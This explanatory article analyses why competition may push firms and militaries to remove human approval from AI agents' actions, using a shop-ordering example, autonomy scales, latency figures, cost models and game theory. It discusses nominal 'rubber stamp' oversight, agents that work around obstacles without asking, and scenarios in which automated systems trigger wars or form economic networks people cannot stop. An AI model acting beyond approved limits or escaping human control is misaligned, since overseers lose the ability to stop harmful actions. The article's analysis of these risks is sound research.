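# Competitive pressure to remove humans from AI decision loops for speed

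## What does it mean to keep a person in an AI system's decision loop?

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions as well as give answers. It might place orders, edit files, send messages or steer a vehicle. Many agents can take certain actions only after a person approves them, and engineers, lawyers and soldiers call that person a "human in the loop". Governments like this arrangement, and in the United States alone, more than forty government policies required human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price noted in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). But approval takes time, and some writers expect firms, traders and armed forces with faster rivals to give it up. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as giving it up, which the usual terms leave unclear.

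### In, on and out of the loop

The owner of a small shop might use an AI agent to order stock. The agent reads the sales records, forecasts next week's demand and draws up orders to suppliers. The owner can set it up in three ways.

With a human in the loop, an AI agent drafts an order for thirty crates of milk but cannot send it until a person completes the approval step by pressing "approve". With a human on the loop, the agent sends the order by itself, and the person gets a notice on their phone and has an hour to cancel. With the human out of the loop, the agent sends the order, the supplier's system accepts it at once, and the person learns about it when the van arrives.

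The three arrangements differ in what happens while the owner is asleep. If she is in the loop, the system doesn't order milk, because it needs her approval. If she is on the loop, it orders the milk, though she could have stopped it. If she is out of the loop, it orders the milk whether or not she is awake.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that a person "on the loop" can override, and those that select targets and fire with no human input. It counted weapons of the second kind as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. Similarly, a person who had a tenth of a second to cancel a milk order, rather than an hour, would not be supervising the system.

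The Pentagon divides the same range differently. Under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone activates it. Operator-supervised weapons, which a person can interrupt, are a subset of the autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) had already noted this overlap in the directive's first version. The same missile battery can therefore be both "on the loop" and "autonomous". The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review the directive, and the categories may change.

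Other fields use the phrase differently. The legal scholar Crootof and her colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including the owner who can only cancel and the owner who approves without looking. They deliberately include ineffective people because the law often puts people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. They still call their definition narrow, since it leaves out the engineers who design a system and the inspectors who evaluate its failures. In machine learning, the human in the loop may be someone who labels data or gives feedback for training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this usage alongside those from aviation and weapons. For a question about speed, the useful sense is that the system must wait for a person's approval, since only required approval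 delays an action.

The terms also describe the arrangement for a given action, not the machine. The shop's agent could need approval for a new supplier but not for milk. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final call on each engagement. That requirement puts the operator in the loop by choice and procedure.

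### What the person supplies

The shop owner can do more than approve each order. She can supply the goal, such as keeping the shelves full without tying up more than £3,000 in stock. She can supply the persistence to keep pursuing it, by opening the ordering program every Monday, trying again when a supplier's website fails, and noticing that Easter is near and deciding what to do next. She can supply the plan by choosing the suppliers, the quantities and the sequence of orders. She can also stop the agent by cutting off its access to the shop's bank account.

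A person can supply the goal, the plan, the persistence and the approval behind a decision, and can easily hand over some of these while keeping others. A business owner who asks a chatbot every Monday what to order, and then places the orders by hand, has handed over much of the planning but kept the rest. If she sets an agent to run every night and approves its drafts each morning, she still approves every order, but the software supplies most of the persistence because she no longer has to remember to restock. She could also stop approving orders altogether and still be the only one who sets the goal.

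Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a convenient scale for this. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, and they name five levels after the role left to that user. Scales of this sort are old: the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces the lineage to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated work under the sea. Applied to the shop, the roles look like this:

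| Owner's role | Who plans the ordering | When the agent needs her | How she can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The owner | For every action: it acts on request, or suggests and waits | She controls the whole workflow |
| Collaborator | Both | To divide the work, and when it gets stuck | She edits the plan or takes over a task |
| Consultant | The agent, with her feedback | For preferences, expertise and direction | She pauses it and requests changes |
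| Approver | The agent | For obstacles, missing passwords and consequential actions | She refuses, or withholds what it needs |
| Observer | The agent | Never | She has an emergency off-switch |

The "approver" role is one step below full autonomy. The approver may list in advance which actions need her consent, and the agent does everything else without asking, so she is in the loop only for the listed actions. The agent's persistence also changes with its level of autonomy. An approver's agent turns to her when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, whereas an observer's agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle.

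The goal is harder to trace to a person. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. Suppose the shop also runs an accounting agent, which instructs the ordering agent to run down stock before the tax year ends. The ordering agent then has a user and a goal, but no person chose that particular goal, though somebody presumably set up the accounts.

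Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before every step. So even as AI improves, the approver stays in the loop unless somebody decides to remove them or lets it happen.

### Three ways for approval to disappear

The plainest way to remove a person from the loop is deletion, in which the owner turns off the approval requirement in the system's settings. Deletion is comparatively easy for an auditor or a regulator to find because a specific person did it on a specific date.

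Approval can also become nominal, when she still presses the button but lacks the time, information or attention she would need to refuse. Forty draft orders arrive at six in the morning while she is unlocking the shop, and she approves all forty. The records look the same as before because they still show a person approving every order. Human Rights Watch quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported lethal autonomous robots, as writing that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". In a more extreme case, a driver can be given control of a car with no time to use it. Crootof and colleagues report sixteen known instances in which Tesla's driving software switched itself off less than one second before impact and passed control to the driver. With software agents the cause is more often repetition, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an "approval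 fatigue" in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Lastly, approval can move from single actions to pre-set limits. The owner writes a rule that lets the agent send any order under £200 for products the shop already sells, from six named suppliers, up to a total of £1,500 a week. The agent must bring her anything else. An automated check, software that allows or blocks another system's actions, enforces the rule. Her approvals drop from forty a week to two or three, which raises the question of whether she is still in the loop.

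A person who sets an AI system's limits in advance, instead of approving each action, has on one view only made her decision earlier. She can tighten the limits the next day, and a rule written without time pressure may reflect more thought than forty approvals tapped on a phone while half asleep. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a somewhat similar practice on warships with the US Navy's Aegis combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of semi-automated and fully automated behaviour, which the captain can then activate. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift to show that whether a human has left the loop depends on what the loop is taken to include. If the task is only moving the car up and down, the human left when lift operators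 did, but if it includes calling the lift and choosing a floor, the passenger still makes most of the decisions.

The opposing answer is that she approved a category of orders without seeing the individual orders in it. Facts can also change after a rule is written. Just Security gives a military example in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the swarm arrives. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but arguably not a search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of tanks as something an operator can select, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. By that standard, the shop owner is out of the loop for small orders because her rule covers kinds of order.

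The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can agree that she controls the limits but not each small order. But under the limits she does lose the chance to refuse a particular order for a reason nobody foresaw. How much this matters depends on how wide the limits are, how often she revisits them, and how much harm a single permitted action can do. At worst the shop wastes £1,500 in a week. A limit on a weapon may fix the place and hour of an attack without capping the damage. That is perhaps why the Pentagon requires a weapon to break off an engagement, or get further input from an operator, if it cannot finish within the intended time and area.

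### How fast people are, and how fast the systems are

Latency is the delay between when an action becomes possible and when it happens, and an approval step adds to it. By rough textbook figures, a person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, longer if they must choose between responses, and an adult reads about 250 words a minute.

The fastest trading systems respond to market data in millionths of a second. One that responds in ten microseconds could do so 25,000 times in the quarter of a second a person takes to react, so even a person on the loop is too late to stop an individual trade. Automated defences against cyberattack often respond within milliseconds, according to Feldman and colleagues. Missile defence is slower, allowing seconds or minutes depending on the missile and its range. That is enough time to press a button but may be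 far too little to work out whether the object on the screen is a missile. Having many targets at once makes the problem worse. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised defensive weapons from its senior review when they are meant to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave too little time or bring too many targets.

With software agents, the bottleneck is usually reading. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. If each of the shop's forty orders comes with a 500-word justification, the owner needs eighty minutes to read them all and under a minute to approve them unread. Her absence can cause a much longer delay than either. A draft order that appears at eleven at night waits eight hours for her to wake up. That wait doesn't matter if the supplier takes orders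 until nine the next morning, unless another shop's agent buys the last of the strawberries at midnight.

The best-known military theory of decision speed is based on that comparison with a rival. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described a decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the OODA loop, and held that one wins by operating inside the opponent's cycle. *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) counts only five pages among 319 earlier slides where the phrase "OODA loop" stands by itself, and dates his first written definition to his last briefing, finished in January 1996. An approval step lengthens the cycle between deciding and acting. Feldman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that successful AI would therefore push people into supervision and finally into the role of a "killswitch operator", though they noted that treaties might prevent this.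 Their account of Boyd also gives a reason to be cautious about speed, because an adversary who corrupts the observing or orienting can cause catastrophic decisions, which a faster cycle would only reach sooner.

### The bearing on catastrophic risk

A human-AI composite is a person and an AI system that together pursue a goal neither pursues alone. The owner and her ordering agent form a harmless one, but a commander with a targeting system or a criminal with a capable hacking agent forms a dangerous one. If the person supplies the goal, the persistence and the approvals, the composite stops when that person refuses, loses interest, gets scared or falls asleep. An autonomous agent doesn't depend on a person in this way, so composites look safer, at least when the person's aims are tolerable. But they are safer only while the person stays involved and can say no. Feng and colleagues observe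 that an agent that can generate revenue after one simple approval from a user poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. If competition for speed then removes that approval too, the system keeps all the capabilities that made the composite dangerous and loses one of the few points at which somebody could have stopped it.

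## Why would competition remove human approval?

The proposal that people should approve whatever an advanced AI system does predates the agents that now ask for approval. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, suggested it as an alternative to machines that act on their own goals. At the time, he was helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI system a safe goal. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a simpler option he called tool AI, a system that only gives advice.

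Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He believed that programmers could separate these two steps in almost all existing software and leave out the action. His proposal is stricter than keeping a human in the loop, because the person performs the action as well as approving it.

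In May 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, asked Karnofsky whether several groups running competing AI advisers would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a person (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky agreed that they would, but he didn't think it mattered much, because he expected that whoever switched on such a system first, even by a day, would gain a decisive advantage. A long contest between several reckless operators was therefore very unlikely, in his view. But he had in mind a system far more powerful than any on sale today, and several of the companies selling today's systems compete closely.

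By 2012 Karnofsky had a different answer to people who predicted a race for power. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead of other teams would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer accepts that someone might want to race and depends on others being able to stop them.

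### People are slow

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied to Karnofsky that AI systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise. Gwern's economic reason is that people limit the systems' performance, and the technical reason is that systems that act become more intelligent. These reasons have different consequences for human approval.

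The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one step of a process, the other steps take up more of the total time, so further improvements to that step help less. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

The pressure would grow as AI improves, by the same arithmetic. Suppose the software takes time *m* to prepare an action and the person takes time *a* to approve it. Dropping approval shortens the cycle from *m + a* to *m*, which makes it 1 + *a/m* times as fast. If the shop's agent needs an hour to draft an order and the owner needs an hour to approve it, dropping approval doubles the speed. If a better agent drafts the order in a minute and the owner still needs an hour, dropping approval makes the cycle 61 times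 as fast. Gwern concludes that a firm might then replace the person with software that is worse in many other respects.

Despite the factor of 61, dropping approval saves the same hour in both cases, and that hour matters only if something depends on it. The formula also assumes that the agent does nothing while it waits. An agent with other work can draft the next forty orders while the owner considers the first. Approval then delays each order but doesn't much reduce the number of orders, at least until the owner runs out of time to read them.

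Gwern argues that people are scarce and error-prone as well as slow. The US Air Force, for example, found it extremely hard to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Gwern's example of human error is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders, but later players left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, wins increasingly came from human errors, including mouse slips, from around 2007, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. But chess favours the machine because the program has all the information relevant to the game. In other work, a person may have information that the AI lacks. A shop owner might refuse an order because the road outside will be closed next week, and her AI agent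 may not know about the closure.

Gwern argues that customers never wanted advice. Someone who asks for a route wants to arrive, preferably without driving. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, but companies now run driverless taxis.

Still, Gwern does not claim that agents must win everywhere. Regulation, unusual circumstances, and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop their adoption, "but the pressure will always be there". This conclusion is weaker than the essay's title suggests, because if the law can hold off that pressure indefinitely, humans need not be removed from the loop.

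### Systems that act learn better

Gwern's technical argument would apply even if people could approve actions instantly. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself based on the resulting rewards. Gwern argues that systems that choose their own actions will become better at everything, including giving advice.

One advantage is that such a system can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale where "too cold" becomes "warm enough", to within one per cent of the scale's length. It needs roughly a hundred random examples, but only about seven if it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining range each time, because every answer halves the range. For toy problems like this, the number of examples needed falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, according to a 2010 survey by Burr Settles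 that Gwern cites.

A fixed set of data may also lack the cases that matter. Random movements of a robot arm would probably include no successful grips, so the system has to try a movement, see how close it came and build on its best attempt. The Go-playing program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a proof that an agent can always at least match a tool. An agent can choose to only give advice, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it can do whatever the tool does.

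Yet little of this concerns human approval. Most of the "actions" Gwern lists happen inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine, how long to keep calculating or which examples to train on, and nobody was proposing that a person approve those. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and the finished program could have recommended moves to a human player who was free to reject them. A firm can likewise train a system by reinforcement learning and still require a person's approval when it uses the system. The exception is a system that has to learn from the real world, for example by running a chemistry experiment and using the result to choose the next one. Waiting for a person's approval slows such a system's learning as well as its actions.

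### War, trade and politics

Gwern's economic argument treats the pace of a contest as given, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that automation itself raises the pace. Armed forces use AI to process more information in less time, which makes combat faster. People then struggle to make well-informed decisions in time, so commanders hand more decisions to AI, and combat speeds up again. The disadvantage of requiring human approval therefore depends on how far the other side has automated. A commander who had ten minutes for a decision last year might have two this year, even if his own forces have not changed.

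Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate how competition could remove human approval with a story in which a new weapon makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Military leaders fear a surprise attack and reluctantly give AI systems more control over retaliation. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. A single malfunction then triggers a "retaliatory" strike, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that armies would behave this way, but it shows how leaders could give up control without being foolish. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that leaders who saw a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they held back might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction instead. Those figures are hypothetical, and leaders are rarely so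 sure of defeat. Most of the people exposed to such a gamble would live in other countries and have no say in it.

The same work describes how competitive selection could remove the human without anyone deciding to. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: things differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build new systems from successful old ones and imitate their rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the systems under the fewest constraints to spread most, because a system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. If human approval is a similar constraint, it could die out without careful firms changing their minds, as those firms shrink and less careful ones grow. However, courts, insurers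 and customers also affect which firms succeed. If firms without approval steps kept losing expensive lawsuits, selection would spread approval instead.

AI researcher Andrew Critch extended the argument to trading partners in his 2021 story "The Production Web". The story is one of two forecasting scenarios in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025). In it, companies gradually automate their management, and the most automated ones can make deals faster. They increasingly trade with each other, until people can no longer steer or stop the network they form. A firm can therefore face pressure from its suppliers and customers as well as its rivals. If a supplier's agent offered the shop a good price for only thirty seconds, the owner could lose the offer while reading it, even if the shop had no local rivals.

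*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also argues that companies which maintain strict human oversight would probably lose out to those that hand substantial control to AI. It explains how this competition could weaken the institutions that might otherwise restrain it. People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them would spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion. If they succeeded, they could replace more people and gain still more influence. Meanwhile, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. The paper is about human influence in general, which can decline even while people still approve individual actions.

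The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would restrain it, and he expects people to interpret events and organise against them. This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily". Neither that answer nor Jedlička's argument that the course of events could branch or reverse shows whether opposition would succeed.

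### The argument in six premises

These writers disagree about many things, but their arguments have a common core. If the following six premises all hold in a field, people in it will stop approving individual actions.

1. The AI system decides well enough alone. It need not decide better than the person, because a firm might accept somewhat worse decisions in return for speed. Approvers who often refuse, and turn out to be right, would be evidence against this premise. If the shop owner stopped one order in ten and the sales figures later bore her out, the agent would not be ready to order alone. A low refusal rate proves much less, since nominal approval produces one too.

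2. The person's delay costs more than the check is worth. This fails if one refused order saves the shop more than a year of late orders costs it. It also fails where waiting is free. But what drives the owner's behaviour is her own comparison of costs, which may leave out harm to other people.

3. Rivals gain by being faster. A late order can cost a shop money without helping anybody else, whereas the claim here is that faster competitors take the customers, the trades or the territory. If fast and slow firms earned similar profits for years, or customers cared only about price and reliability, speed would not be giving rivals the advantage that the argument requires.

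4. At least one rival cuts the approval step. With many rivals this becomes likely even if each is cautious. If each of twenty firms had a 10 per cent chance of dropping approval, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 88 per cent. The evidence against it would be a field in which the software has long been good enough and speed pays, yet every firm still waits for a person. That might happen after an accident that frightened all the firms at once, because their choices would no longer be independent.

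5. The others must follow or lose. A slower firm that kept its approval step and stayed in business long after a faster rival had dropped theirs would count against this. The loss also has to be serious, and a shop that loses two per cent of its sales can probably carry on as before. Whether one rival's gain forces the others to act depends on the payoffs, for which there are formal conditions.

6. Nobody can stop them. The clearest counterexample would be a law, treaty or industry agreement that preserved approval where dropping it would pay. It would have to bind the firms or states with the most to gain from cheating, and inspectors would need to tell real approval from nominal approval. Firms might also stop themselves, if they had their own reasons to keep control.

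Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that he doubted his forecast partly because it contained "too many ANDs", and the same objection could apply to this argument. If each of its six premises had an 80 per cent chance of holding in a given industry, independently of the rest, all six would hold together only about 26 per cent of the time. In practice, the premises affect each other. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each rival that automates increases how much the others lose by delaying, so they are more likely to have to follow. The odds could therefore be much higher than 26 per cent in a fast-moving contest, and close to zero in an industry where nobody gains from speed.

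Even if all six premises hold, it follows only that people will stop approving actions one at a time. A firm under pressure could instead approve limits in advance and leave a person in charge of those. People may also drop approval where no rival is pressing them. Karnofsky suggested that programmers could skip some human reviews of an AI system's data collection once the steps had proved reliable. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described writing a program that answered a question, waiting until it did so reliably, and then letting it act with as little human input as possible, because there was always more work to do. So a firm's removal of an approval step is not, on its own, evidence that competition caused it.

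### Specialisation instead of competition

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied to Gwern that the difference between tools and agents is mostly one of specialisation, not competition. He argues that the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict static data, such as a huge collection of text. The resulting model doesn't act. Developers then add a light "adapter" to make it useful for a particular purpose, such as answering questions in a chat. Barak said the large model accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

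This is a serious answer to Gwern's technical argument, because it suggests that most of a system's intelligence can come from prediction without any action in the world. It may be weaker now than it was for GPT-3.5, since developers now rely more on reinforcement learning. But it barely affects the economic argument, because the shop owner takes just as long to read an order whether the agent learned by predicting text or by trial and error. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he explicitly does not claim that humans must always be in the loop.

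If Barak is right that nearly all the cost and skill lie in a large model that only predicts, a rival could, if anything, remove the approval step more easily. A firm that already has the model would need comparatively little extra work to turn an adviser into an agent. Tallinn suggested as much in 2011, when he asked Karnofsky whether it would be trivial to add a loop that acted on an adviser's predictions. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely". His case for tool AI depended on programmers being able to separate advice from action, but programmers who can do that can usually also connect the two.

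## When does cutting an approval step pay, and when does it force rivals to follow?

A firm might drop human approval because the check costs more than it saves, even if it has no rivals. It might also drop approval it would rather keep because a rival has done so. The calculation for a single firm is simpler, and much of it also applies to competition between firms.

### Thirty seconds, sixty times

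Suppose an AI agent has a 60-step task, and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step. If the agent needs 10 seconds of machine time per step, the task takes 40 minutes with approval and 10 minutes without, so dropping approval makes it 4 times as fast. If a better agent needs only 1 second per step, the task takes 31 minutes with approval and 1 minute without, so dropping approval makes it 31 times as fast.

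As with the shop's orders, cutting approval saves the same time in both cases, here half an hour. The slower agent could have finished three tasks in that time, and the faster agent thirty. If each task earns the firm £2, the same sixty approvals cost it £6 with the slower agent and £60 with the faster one. Faster AI therefore makes human approval more expensive, at least where more work is waiting and the agent sits idle while the person decides.

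The number of approvals also matters. If the person approves the whole task once, in 30 seconds, the faster agent needs 90 seconds instead of 60. Reading the results of sixty steps properly would probably take longer than 30 seconds, but most of the delay in this example comes from asking for approval at every step.

### Waiting and reading

For part of those 30 seconds, the request may be waiting while the person does something else. A firm can offset this wait by running several tasks at once. Suppose the person takes 25 seconds to get to each request and 5 seconds to read it. One agent at 1 second a step finishes a task every 31 minutes, but six agents working in parallel finish nearly twelve tasks an hour. More agents barely help, because each task needs five minutes of reading, which limits the person to twelve tasks an hour. If the person instead reads for the full 30 seconds, the limit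 is two tasks an hour, however many agents the firm runs.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as the number of outputs reviewers must check multiplied by the time it takes to read each one at the required depth. The firm has to compare this load with the hours its reviewers have. Running more agents in parallel increases the load without adding reviewer hours.

Good timing can still make better use of a person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time spent answering and for the delay to each task. The agents ask for information rather than permission, such as which time zone defines a business day or whether customers can combine two discounts. An agent that has other parts of its task to work on can do better by asking early, since the answer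 may arrive before it runs out of work. In simulated cases, a policy that took account of how the agents' questions delay one another reduced the total penalty by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules. The same approach should work for approvals, unless every step depends on the one before.

Adding agents to hide the wait for approval works less well as the reviewer gets busier, and eventually it creates more waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory, in which the average wait before a reviewer starts on a request is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is already taken. If requests arrive at random and reviews average 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a request waits an average of 30 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, four and a half minutes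 at 90 per cent, and nine and a half minutes at 95 per cent.

### The break-even rule

To decide whether an approval step is worth its delay, a firm needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *q* the share of harmful actions that the person catches, *L* the loss when a harmful action goes through, and *D* the cost of the delay, including the person's time. Without approval, the firm expects to lose *pL* on each action. With approval, it expects to lose *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *D*. Approval is therefore the cheaper arrangement when

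*p* × *q* × *L* > *D*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two per cent of the draft orders from the shop's ordering agent are bad, the owner catches half of the bad ones, and a bad order costs £300. Her approval is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × £300 = £3 an order. Reading an order takes her a minute, which costs 25p if her time is worth £15 an hour. One order in ten also misses a delivery while it waits for her, at a cost of £10, which adds an average of £1 an order. Approval therefore costs £1.25 an order and saves £3, so she should keep approving.

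Small changes can reverse the result. If a better agent makes bad orders only 0.5 per cent of the time, the owner's approval is worth 75p and no longer pays. If she is tired and catches only a fifth of the bad orders, her approval is worth £1.20 and again does not pay. She might therefore reasonably stop approving orders because the agent is good or because she is bad at checking it, and she needs to measure her catch rate to know which.

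The owner may also refuse good orders. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's archive, counts both false alarms and misses for the person and the machine. If the owner refuses 3 per cent of good orders and loses £10 on each refusal, that adds an average of about 30p per good order to the cost of her approval.

Orders vary widely around these averages. An order to an unknown supplier might have a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and cost £1,000 if it did, so checking it would be worth £50. Checking a routine milk order might be worth a penny or two. The owner would do best to check the order to the unknown supplier and let the milk order through. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule of this kind, under which a reviewer should check an AI system's draft only if its chance of error exceeds θ/(κ*K*). Here θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, κ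 measures how quickly reviewing removes errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the threshold for checking, θ, rises when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. When they made risky drafts more common in a worked example, the queue grew and θ rose from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent. A sensible reviewer would then approve a draft with a 30 per cent chance of error, which the same reviewer would have checked when the queue was shorter. Approval fatigue can make matters worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval, and reports a worse outcome for the guard with more oversight. The catch rate *q* therefore depends partly on how often the firm asks for approval.

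*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) shows how much the right decision can depend on the loss from asking a person. After a failure, a robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person one question first. Under the paper's assumptions, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40 per cent of the time should ask, because its expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80 per cent accuracy it should act, because the expected losses are 4.8 and 3.0. These figures assume that a question adds 3 units of loss, in which case the robot should ask only when its accuracy is below 59 per cent. If a question adds 6 units, that threshold falls to 24 per cent, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

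Progress in AI seems likely to lower *p* and raise *D*, both of which weaken the case for approval. But firms may give better agents larger budgets and more dangerous equipment, which raises *L*. If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes but each one causes ten times the loss, it needs just as much checking.

### Adding a rival

The break-even rule leaves out competitors. Suppose firms A and B sell the same service, and each must choose whether to keep approval. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one cuts it, that firm earns 4 by taking customers from the other, which earns 1. If both cut it, each earns 2, because each has paid for a faster system and neither has gained customers. The table shows A's earnings in this game and in two variations where errors reduce the firms' earnings. All the numbers are invented.

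| What errors cost | Both keep | Only A keeps | Only A cuts | Both cut | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to either firm | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Cut, whatever B does |
| 2 to each firm that cuts | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Keep, whatever B does |
| 2 to both firms if either cuts | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Do the same as B |

If errors cost the firms nothing, cutting approval earns A 4 instead of 3 when B keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 when B also cuts it. B faces the same choice, so both cut approval and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say that competition will force humans out of the loop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to build human-level AI as a matrix of this kind, then disputes it, arguing that the gains from winning may be overestimated and that racing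 makes opponents more likely to race.

Now suppose each firm pays 2 for the errors it makes without approval. A firm that cuts approval alone earns 2, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping it. If B cuts anyway, A earns 1 by keeping approval and 0 by following B. Without that charge, cutting gained a firm 1 whether or not its rival cut, so any charge above 1 is enough to deter it. The firms don't need a treaty or trust in each other. The break-even rule still applies, but the cost of the delay now includes the customers that a slower firm loses.

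The result changes if one firm's errors hurt both firms equally. For example, an accident with A's agent might also frighten customers away from B's. If B keeps approval, A should keep it too, since its payoff is 3 rather than 2. But if B cuts approval, the accident happens whatever A does, and A loses less if it cuts too. With these numbers, each firm will keep approval only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. It is stable for both firms to keep approval or for both to cut it, because neither gains by changing alone.

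Real people may not respond to these charges as the table implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, describes the setback as losing everything the player has earned. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose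 it more when they were behind. This looks more like copying a rival than weighing up a charge, though players in a short game have less to lose than a firm and no legal advice.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of the trade-off between speed and safety in AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

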